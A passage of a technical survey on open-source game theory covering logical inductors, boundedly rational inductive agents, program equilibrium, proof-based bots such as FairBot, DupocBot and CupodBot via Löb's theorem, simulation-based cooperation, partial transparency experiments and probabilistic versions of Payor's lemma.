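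A reasonable conjecture is that both prices again converge to 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a series of sentences looks random to every program with a comparable running time, an inductor prices the sentences at the frequency with which they are true. But the theorems don't guarantee that the players' moves look random to each other, or that heads comes up half the time.

### Agents that test promises

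An inductor makes forecasts but does not choose actions. An agent could take the action with the highest expected payoff according to an inductor, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that this fails because it depends on claims about what would follow from actions the agent does not take. Randomising the agent's choices would help, but they do not think rationality should require it. They conjecture that inductors with random or pseudorandom choices could still be used to build agents of the kind they propose.

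In their theory, an agent gets a finite list of options in each round, chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The options it does not choose have no defined reward. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis has the same form, since it recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
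- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it by following its recommendations. The rewards in these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit, or the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis.

Their main example resembles the case where Evader reads Matcher's forecast. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. But a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so a boundedly rational inductive agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate of its reward is at least 0.5, so its average reward must also be at least 0.5 in the limit. B pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it, so the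 agent chooses A in nearly all rounds.

The agent judges each option by what happens when it takes that option. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that such agents generally choose what evidential decision theory recommends.

The agent holds an auction among its hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so one that fails early can bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks to 0, which keeps the agent's overestimates small on average.

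The resulting agent needs only slightly more time than its slowest hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis within a given time limit cannot itself run within that limit. If two such agents are equally fast, neither is in general guaranteed to cover a hypothesis that works by running the other.

Their theorem about games permits many outcomes. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee with one fixed action, whatever the other player does. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this on average, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, any two such agents get at least their maximin payoffs in the limit, provided their hypotheses include some very simple ones.

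In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defection guarantees only 1, so two of these agents can learn to cooperate for 3 each. Each cares only about the current round, so their cooperation doesn't depend on a threat of later punishment. With the payoffs divided by 5, both estimate that they will receive about 0.6. Each agent must still test a hypothesis that recommends defection and predicts a payoff of 0.9, but if the other player also defects in those rounds, each test yields only 0.2. Because the result repeatedly falls short of the prediction, the agent may go on cooperating.

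The same freedom allows a poor result in Matching Pennies. Any fixed move can lose, so each player's maximin payoff is 0, and the theorem allows a pair in which Matcher wins about 99% of the rounds and Evader about 1%. This could happen if Evader nearly always plays heads and tests tails only in rounds when Matcher also plays tails.

Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of play converge to mixed Nash equilibria. Their theorem implies that some pairs of agents do not converge to one, so proving convergence would require further conditions on how the agents schedule their tests.

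### No guarantee for any particular day

Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. One could also replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense, so the logical induction criterion implies nothing about the outcome of a match that lasts a million rounds.

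Their algorithm is also extremely slow, because it finds prices by brute-force search and must eventually account for every efficient trader. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and describe its convergence bounds as poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

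A faster algorithm could not remove all of these limits. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* considers two requirements the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for an inductive logic. Its language should be rich enough for science, including arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. The paper combines these with the logician Haim Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability that every number has some property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers up to n have it.

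| Requirements for probabilities over arithmetic | Can one function meet them all? |
|---|---|
| Coherent, certain of every theorem, and computable | No |
| Coherent, certain of every theorem, and approximable from below or from above | No |
| Coherent, certain of every theorem, and limit-computable | Yes |
| Coherent, certain of every theorem, satisfying Gaifman's condition, and definable in arithmetic | No |

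Approximating a probability from below would at least make each estimate a lower bound, but limit-computable estimates give no bound in either direction. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* contrasts this with large-sample statistics, where scientists can often tell how fast an estimate improves.

The paper does not discuss logical inductors, but its results apply to their limiting prices, which are coherent and certain of every theorem. Those prices are limit-computable, so they are as accessible as such probabilities can be. Each day's prices are computable but not coherent. The paper ends with the open problem of defining a computable probability function that learns logic gradually. Logical inductors are a plausible answer, if one accepts not knowing how fast they learn.

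Logical inductors also violate Gaifman's condition, which affects what they can conclude about an opponent. Suppose an opponent plays heads in round n unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the opponent always plays heads, and Peano arithmetic can prove this for each round separately. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic therefore becomes certain of heads in each individual round. But "the opponent always plays heads" is equivalent to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting price of any unprovable sentence is below 1, so the inductor never becomes certain that the opponent will always play heads.

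## Programs that read each other's code and prove or simulate

Logical inductors learn to predict each other over many rounds, but the theorems about them guarantee nothing about any single round. Two programs that interact only once have to rely on each other's source code. If each simply runs the other, neither finishes. They can avoid this by comparing their source code, searching for a proof of what the other will do, or simulating the other with a chance of stopping at each step.

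### Submitting a program instead of a move

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium. Each player of a game submits a program that takes the other players' code as input and outputs the player's move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, so no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

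The standard example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who both submit CliqueBot get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1.

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates his theorem that these are the payoffs that independent mixed strategies can produce and that give every player at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify. In Matching Pennies it is 1/2 and the two payoffs always add up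 to 1, so both players get 1/2 in every program equilibrium, the same as if they couldn't read each other's code.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text and ignores behaviour. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two copies will defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one of them. A version in Python and a version in C++ will also defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but the list would cover only programs the programmer had foreseen.

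### The box and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a more flexible program called FairBot, which comes from unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

To see what two FairBots do, we write □φ (read "box φ") for the sentence "PA has a proof of φ", where φ is any sentence. Löb's theorem is that if PA proves "□φ → φ", then PA proves φ.

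Critch illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If PA proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the diagonal lemma. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. The lemma provides a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "□L → φ".
2. Now reason inside PA, and suppose □L. Since L is provable, so is the equivalent sentence □L → φ. PA can also check a proof of L, so □L is itself provable. These two facts together make φ provable, which gives □φ.
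3. By assumption, □φ implies φ. So PA proves □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. It therefore proves □L as well, and φ follows from step 3.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The first cooperates if it finds a proof of B, and the second if it finds a proof of A. So PA proves both □B → A and □A → B, just from the programs' definitions.

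A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B both hold. This is the assumption of Löb's theorem with "A and B" as φ, so PA proves "A and B". Both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The two programs cooperate without either waiting for the other's output, because the proof uses only their definitions. Most people expect both proof searches to fail, usually because they think each program waits for the other to move first. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

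FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if PA proves only true sentences, the opponent does cooperate. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, since each gets 3 and a player who switched to a program that defects against FairBot would get 1.

As Critch notes, no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates. A causal decision theorist might object that a FairBot, once it has its proof, could defect without affecting the other's output and so get 5. But a program that did this would not be FairBot, and its opponent, reading different code, would find no proof of cooperation.

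Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

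The second test needs a stronger theory than PA. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that a false sentence has no proof, because doing so would prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second search in PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined so far is not a program, since no program can decide in general whether a sentence has a proof. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it. He writes □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters".

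Critch shows that two of these programs cooperate by proving a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length. Let p(k) be a sentence about the number k, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself", and let f(k) be a length limit that depends on k. Suppose the proof system can prove, for all k at once, that p(k) holds if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two FairBots, f(k) is k.

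The required growth is slow. Löb's argument has the same steps for every k, so its length changes only where k appears, and writing k takes about log₂ k binary digits. Raising k from a thousand to a million allows proofs 1,000 times as long but adds only 10 digits to k.

Step 2 takes additional proof length because the system has to prove that a proof exists. If the original proof has length n, Critch writes E(n) for the length needed to prove that it exists. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. He expects E to be roughly proportional to its input in a well-designed system, in which case a limit of k is far more than enough.

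Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replace this expectation with a proof for one system. Their bound on the proof length needed is a polynomial of degree 16, which is still low enough for cooperation when k is large. But (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³², so the bound is no evidence that cooperation begins at limits a computer could search. The length actually needed may be far shorter. Neither paper calculates the value of k at which cooperation begins.

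Critch's result also covers two different programs with different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever it has a proof, within its limit, that the other cooperates. Each limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If both limits are high enough, the programs cooperate.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Later papers use the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", for FairBotₖ. Its counterpart, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell listed the result of a match between the two as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument.

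The proof system is PA with two extra symbols, one for cooperation and one for defection. The only axiom about these symbols is that one equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, while CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Swapping the symbols for cooperation and defection turns each sentence into the other, so with the same limit k, both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that CupodBot cooperates. The system proves only true sentences, so both searches must fail. By default, DupocBot then defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0.

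DupocBot defects even though CupodBot cooperates, because no proof that CupodBot cooperates fits within the limit. When each program meets its own copy, it does the opposite of its default. By Löb's theorem, two DupocBots with a high enough limit cooperate, and by symmetry two CupodBots defect.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof is valid. Language models wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines. Lean's core program checks all the proofs, so this does not weaken them, but readers still have to trust an existing logic library and ten basic definitions. Duclaux and colleagues also corrected the 2022 paper's claim that a certain program cooperates with CooperateBot. The program defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. With a high enough limit,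 it defects against everyone. A proof that it defects would make its condition true, since "if I cooperate, then …" holds automatically when it does not cooperate. It then follows from Löb's theorem that such a proof exists.

The Lean library covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs and determines the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on whether there is a short enough proof that a search fails. For example, CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. It cooperates with DupocBot only because its search finds no such proof. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of up to that length fails. Finding one would settle the open question in logic of whether a theory can prove, in only about n symbols, that none of its proofs of up to n symbols reaches a contradiction.

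### Simulation with a chance of stopping

A program can also predict an opponent by running it, as long as the chain of simulations is certain to end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's move against it and copies that move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

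Suppose two players submit this program with ε = 0.05. The first program usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain contains 1/0.05 = 20 runs on average, counting the first. It continues beyond 100 runs with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and it goes on forever with probability 0. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both players always cooperate.

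The program cooperates with an unconditional defector 5% of the time. The defector's expected payoff is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, and the program's is 0.95. The program is therefore slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot, but the defector still gets much less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

If ε is too large, an opponent gains by defecting. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022), the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and two of these programs are in equilibrium for ε up to 2/3. Raising the highest payoff to 5 lowers the limit to 1/3, because above that an opponent gains by defecting some of the time.

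The 2022 note also proves that the simulating program and DupocBot cooperate. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, whether it copies DupocBot or cooperates outright. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make DupocBot cooperate, and so make the simulating program cooperate too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot has to accept a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability, such as 95% when ε is 0.05. Two players can therefore choose quite different methods and still cooperate without agreeing on one beforehand, which CliqueBot does not allow.

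Simulation is harder with three players. If each program cooperates outright with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise simulates both of the others, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average. The process then has only about a 5% chance of stopping, and otherwise the number of simulations grows without end.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines the number of levels of simulation, and each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, so it has fewer levels left. The programs can then respond to a whole history of simulated moves, as players in a repeated game would. They can achieve every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. Simulation-based programs cannot achieve all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness.

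### Beliefs about the opponent's program

All of these programs have the opponent's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A rule called a transparency map assigns a distribution to each possible opponent. Transparency is full when the map always gives the actual program probability 1. If it gives the same distribution for every opponent, the players learn nothing about each other and are in effect playing the ordinary game.

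Information between these extremes helps only if it reveals something about behaviour. Suppose each player could replace any program it submits with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in this case, program equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs have the same outcomes as the ordinary game's equilibria without randomisation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

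In their experiments, a program checks each possible opponent separately and adds up the probabilities of those with which it would cooperate. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, its level of caution. For example, suppose the adapted version of DupocBot assigns probability 0.6 to a copy of itself, 0.25 to CooperateBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.85, and it cooperates if α is 0.8 but defects if α is 0.9. If it cooperates and the opponent is DefectBot, it gets the worst payoff.

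The experiments used a library of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate the opponent against fixed test programs. The payoffs were 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common.

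With full transparency, some equilibria had full cooperation, some had full defection, and in one the players both cooperated 11/18 of the time. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. All 1,000 simulated populations, which began with random mixtures of the programs, reached full cooperation.

The partial-transparency experiments used two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals gave more probability to programs that act like the real opponent, and syntactic signals gave more to programs whose code is similar to the opponent's. The transparency level, from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. The table shows the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

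| Caution (α) | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of behavioural signals, where they cycled without settling.

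The last row follows from the design, because unless transparency is complete, the signals give every program some probability, and a program with α = 1 then always finds some opponent it would not cooperate with. The other rows are more informative, but they assume that DupocBot fails to find its proof in the two undecided pairings that involve programs in this library. If it succeeds in both, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency, so there is no single threshold. The results also cover only eight chosen programs, and a player who could write a new one might upset an equilibrium. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each defect against only one named opponent, the share of populations that reached full cooperation under full transparency fell from 100% to 97.5%.

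### Proof systems, search costs and unreadable opponents

FairBot can be exploited if its proof system proves false statements. Suppose a FairBot searches for proofs in PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this theory, but the added axiom is false. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent would then defect, but this FairBot would prove that the opponent cooperates, cooperate itself and get 0. Yet Barasz and colleagues show that the same FairBot still cooperates with one that uses PA+1, which has the opposite axiom, that PA is consistent. Two FairBots cooperate if both can prove everything in some shared theory that is strong enough for Löb's argument.

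The result for DupocBot and CupodBot is more sensitive to the choice of system, because it requires the two proofs to have exactly the same length. In a system that treats the two actions differently, one proof might fit within the limit when the other does not. If only DupocBot's search succeeded, for example, both programs would cooperate.

The computation needed to search for proofs is a more practical obstacle. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100, and useful proofs are much longer. Duclaux and colleagues describe the search as finite but impractical, and they prove theorems about what their programs do instead of running them. Real theorem provers save time by trying promising steps first, but they can miss proofs that exist. The argument for two FairBots requires each to cooperate whenever a proof exists within its limit, so it does not automatically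 apply to programs that search selectively. Under a related result, Payor's lemma, programs can cooperate based on a high probability instead of a proof.

A program may be able to read an opponent's code but not reason about it. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A FairBot defects if it finds no proof of cooperation, even if the network would have cooperated. Simulation only requires running the network, though the network must also respond sensibly to the program it faces. Cooper and colleagues suggest that language models could play such games with prompts as their programs.

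## Cooperation on a high probability instead of a proof

FairBot could cooperate with more opponents if it accepted a high probability of their cooperation instead of a proof. But two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which fails if "provable" is replaced with "probable". A simpler result by James Payor still partly holds with this replacement.

### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma is that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable. Its proof uses two rules for □. By necessitation, if a sentence is provable, so is the claim that it is provable. By distribution, □(a → b) and □a together imply □b.

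1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology, because if x is true, then "if □x, then x" is true as well.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Necessitation puts a box around line 1, and distribution moves the box onto each side.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the lemma's assumption.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Line 4 is provable, so necessitation applies to it.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

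The proof of Löb's theorem needs a specially constructed sentence L and the rule that □x implies □□x. The proof of Payor's lemma needs neither, because the form of x itself supports the argument. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) counts about 6 lines of logic to prove cooperation with Payor's lemma and about 18 with Löb's theorem.

Critch applies the lemma to a group of three agents. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □E mean that each agent's proof system proves E. Each agent cooperates if its system proves □E → E, the statement that the group will cooperate if all three systems prove that it will. If all three systems prove □E → E, all three agents cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E is provable. By Payor's lemma, E is then provable, and the group cooperates. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, also by Critch, calls □E → E the group's trustworthiness, so each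 member joins once it has verified that the group is trustworthy.

With two players, the same idea gives an agent A that cooperates with B exactly when □(□A → B) holds, where the letters also stand for the claims that the agents cooperate. Payor describes this kind of choice as doing X if one can prove that the outcome will be good if one does X. In the comments on Critch's post, readers showed that the agent is never exploited:

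- If A cooperates, it has found a proof. PA can check that proof, so A provably cooperates, and PA can prove this too, which gives □□A.
- Distribution combines □□A with □(□A → B) to give □B, so B provably cooperates.

The converse also holds, since a proof of B easily extends to a proof of □A → B. A therefore cooperates exactly when B provably cooperates, which is FairBot's rule. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) presented a "Payorian FairBot" of this kind as an improvement, because proving that two of them cooperate takes two levels of one agent imagining another, instead of four. Its author followed it in July 2026 with the post "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". For two players who rely on proofs, the lemma simplifies the reasoning but doesn't change the behaviour.

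### Why distribution fails for probabilities

Now let □x mean that P(x) is above a fixed threshold p. With p = 0.9, distribution would require that if a and a → b each have a probability above 0.9, so does b. Here is a counterexample:

| Case | Probability | Is a → b true? |
|---|---|---|
| a and b both true | 0.84 | yes |
| a true, b false | 0.08 | no |
| a and b both false | 0.08 | yes |

Both a and a → b have probability 0.92, but b has only 0.84, because the two 8% chances of error fall in different cases and add up. In general, if a and a → b are both above p, we can conclude only that b is above 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. Combining b with another implication above 0.9 would lower the guarantee to 0.7. Löb's proof uses distribution to combine two claims that are merely believed, so its conclusion would be about a lower threshold than the one it began with.

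Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) observes that Payor's proof uses distribution only once, in line 2, where the implication is a tautology and has no chance of being false. Abram Demski therefore makes two weaker assumptions:

- If a is provable, then "P(a) = 1" is provable.
- If a → b is provable, then "P(a) ≤ P(b)" is provable.

Only lines 2 and 5 of the proof depend on rules for the box. For line 2, x → (□x → x) is provable, so by the second assumption P(x) is at most P(□x → x). If P(x) is above p, then P(□x → x) is too, which is line 2. For line 5, □x → x is provable, so by the first assumption it has probability 1, which is above any threshold below 1. The other lines are ordinary logic, so x is again provable.

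### Three agents with different thresholds

Suppose A, B and C share a probability function P that meets Demski's assumptions. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let S be the sentence "if P(E) is above 0.9, then E". A cooperates if P(S) is above 0.7, B if it is above 0.8, and C if it is above 0.9; each defects otherwise.

If P(S) is above 0.9, it is above all three thresholds, so everyone cooperates. So "If P(S) is above 0.9, then E" is provable, which is the assumption of Payor's lemma for p = 0.9. By the lemma, E is provable and all three cooperate. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) gives the general form of this argument, in which S contains the highest threshold in the group.

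A lower number would not work. Suppose S were "if P(E) is above 0.7, then E". Line 4 would have to show that everyone cooperates if P(E) is above 0.7. Since E implies S, P(S) would also be above 0.7, which is enough for A but might not be for B or C. A higher number such as 0.95 does work, because any probability above 0.95 is also above every member's threshold.

The threshold of C, the most cautious agent, does not make cooperation less likely, because E is provable and so P(E) is 1. The result would be the same with thresholds of 0.1 or 0.999. The agents' willingness to act on a probability of 0.9 matters for the proof, but they all end up acting on a probability of 1.

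In the comments on Kumar's post, a reader considered unreliable agents, which probably, but not certainly, cooperate when their conditions are met. Suppose that in this case P gives each of the three agents a probability above 0.95 of cooperating. Their chances of failure add up to less than 0.15, so P(E) is above 0.85. If we change each agent's condition to match, we can use "P(E) is above 0.85" as x in the lemma and conclude that this sentence is provable. If each agent's probability were only just above 2/3, the lower bound on P(E) would be barely above 0. Demski replied that the conclusion is also a weaker kind of claim because it is about what the agents believe, so whether they actually cooperate depends on how good their estimates are.

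### Can any probability function meet the assumptions?

Demski was not sure that his assumptions were reasonable. A function that gives every sentence probability 1 satisfies them, but it is useless. To exclude it, he suggested two more axioms, that refutable sentences get probability 0 and that P(a) + P(b) = P(a and b) + P(a or b). He did not know whether the resulting system was consistent, given that it can express the probabilistic liar.

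Kumar argued that Christiano's logic meets the requirements that the two original assumptions place on the box. He assumed that P gives a sentence probability 1 exactly when the base theory proves it. Demski objected that this assumption is false. The liar with threshold 1 has probability 1 in Christiano's logic but is neither true nor provable.

Replacing "provable" with "has probability 1" throughout does not fully repair the argument. Necessitation survives, because an agent with P(x) = 1 is certain that P(x) is above 0.9, but line 2 can fail. Suppose x → y has probability 1, so that P(x) is at most P(y). Line 2 then requires the agent to be certain that if P(x) is above 0.9, so is P(y). By the reflection principle, the agent is certain of this if P(x) is below 0.9 or P(y) is above 0.9. But both probabilities may be exactly 0.9, and then Christiano's agent cannot be certain that P(x) is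 not above 0.9. Kumar treats this case as harmless because P(x) is in fact not above 0.9.

This gap can break up the group of three. Christiano's fixed-point proof still works if we consider only functions for which P(E) and P(S) are both exactly 0.9. A and B then cooperate, while C defects because 0.9 is not above 0.9. The agents consider two possibilities:

- With probability 0.9, P(S) is infinitesimally above 0.9 and everyone cooperates.
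- With probability 0.1, P(E) is infinitesimally above 0.9 but P(S) is not, and C defects.

The second possibility violates the rules of probability, because E implies S and so cannot be more probable than S. The agents' probabilities obey this rule, but the agents are not certain of this. Demski had identified this gap before Kumar wrote his post. Christiano's paper is about an agent's knowledge of the values of its probabilities, but the lemma also requires knowledge of the rules they follow. Reflective oracles also leave the result undetermined when a probability exactly equals the threshold. Kumar later added a note that his post's framing was "somewhat confused" and should not be taken literally, though he stood by some of its core intuitions.

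Cieśliński and colleagues published a theory, RKf, that supplies the missing rules a year before Demski's post. RKf has Demski's first assumption as a rule. They also prove within RKf that if φ → ψ has probability 1, then P(φ) is at most P(ψ). Together with the first assumption, this gives the second. RKf also implies both of his additional axioms. Since RKf is consistent, all four of Demski's principles are consistent together. The probabilistic version of Payor's lemma also holds in RKf. The diagonal lemma provides sentences that describe the three agents' choices, so the example needs no new axioms.

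This settles consistency but not whether a program could reason this way. No program can compute these probabilities, for the same reason that none can compute Christiano's P. A logical inductor approaches certainty about each theorem only over time, so the lemma does not apply directly to its prices on any given day.

### Exploiting an agent that acts on probabilities

The safety proof, which shows that the two-player agent is never exploited, uses full distribution and the step from □A to □□A. Neither is available in the probabilistic version. A reader of Demski's post noticed that the lemma avoids the step from □A to □□A but the safety proof does not.

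Adding Demski's axiom that refutable sentences get probability 0 makes the group strategy easy to exploit. Suppose A uses the group strategy against DefectBot, and let E be "A and DefectBot both cooperate".

1. DefectBot's code implies that E is false, so "P(E) = 0" is provable.
2. S is "if P(E) is above 0.9, then E". The condition is provably false, so S is provable.
3. P(S) is therefore 1, which is above A's threshold, and A cooperates.

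With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A gets 0 and DefectBot gets 5. A has full information about DefectBot and is certain that it will defect. A cooperates only because it tests whether believing in mutual cooperation would make it happen, and a belief that A certainly does not hold passes this test trivially. The proof-based strategy avoids this problem because A would have to prove that E is unprovable, and PA cannot prove this of any sentence.

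A could also require P(E) itself to be above 0.9. This protects it against DefectBot, but it removes the guarantee of cooperation between agents that use the strategy. They all cooperate if they all assign E probability 1, and they all defect if they all assign it probability 0. Either belief is correct if all the agents hold it, so they face a coordination problem again.

Even this more careful agent can lose if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose it gives the opponent's cooperation a probability of 0.9 and cooperates.

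| How often such opponents cooperate | Agent's expected payoff | Opponent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the belief is calibrated) | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 1/3 of the time | 1 | 4.33 |
| never | 0 | 5 |

If the belief is calibrated, the agent gets 2.7 on average, well above the 1 it would get from mutual defection. If such opponents actually cooperate less than a third of the time, the agent would do better with mutual defection. Both comparisons assume that the opponent would defect if the agent did. If the opponent cooperated 90% of the time whatever the agent did, the agent would get 4.6 on average by defecting.

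A calibrated agent can still lose a little to a skilful opponent. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3, while one that defects 10% of the time without lowering the agent's probability gets 3.2 on average. An agent that cooperates at a probability of 0.7 could lose more, since an opponent that defects 30% of the time would average 3.6. FairBot avoids such losses by requiring a proof.

### What Demski's comparison leaves open

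In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), Demski calls □x "belief", □x → x "reliability" and □(□x → x) "trust", meaning belief in one's own reliability. By Löb's theorem, trust implies belief. By Payor's lemma, belief follows if one can prove that trust would make x true.

Demski argues that the first result cannot carry over to probabilities, because an agent can be confident that its belief about x is accurate while giving x a very low probability. This is a good explanation of why Löb's theorem fails, but it also describes A's position against DefectBot. The probabilistic lemma is still valid there, but the strategy built on it cooperates with a known defector.

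He also considers how to turn each result into a general method for making decisions. With Löb's theorem, an agent can search for provable consequences of each action and take the action whose consequences are best. This works in proof-based decision theory but is fragile, because a small difference in what two agents' proof systems can prove may determine whether they cooperate, even if both agents think both systems are almost certainly sound. Critch's use of Payor's lemma requires someone to specify in advance which outcome counts as cooperation. Demski has not found a version that chooses the outcome itself when beliefs are probabilistic.

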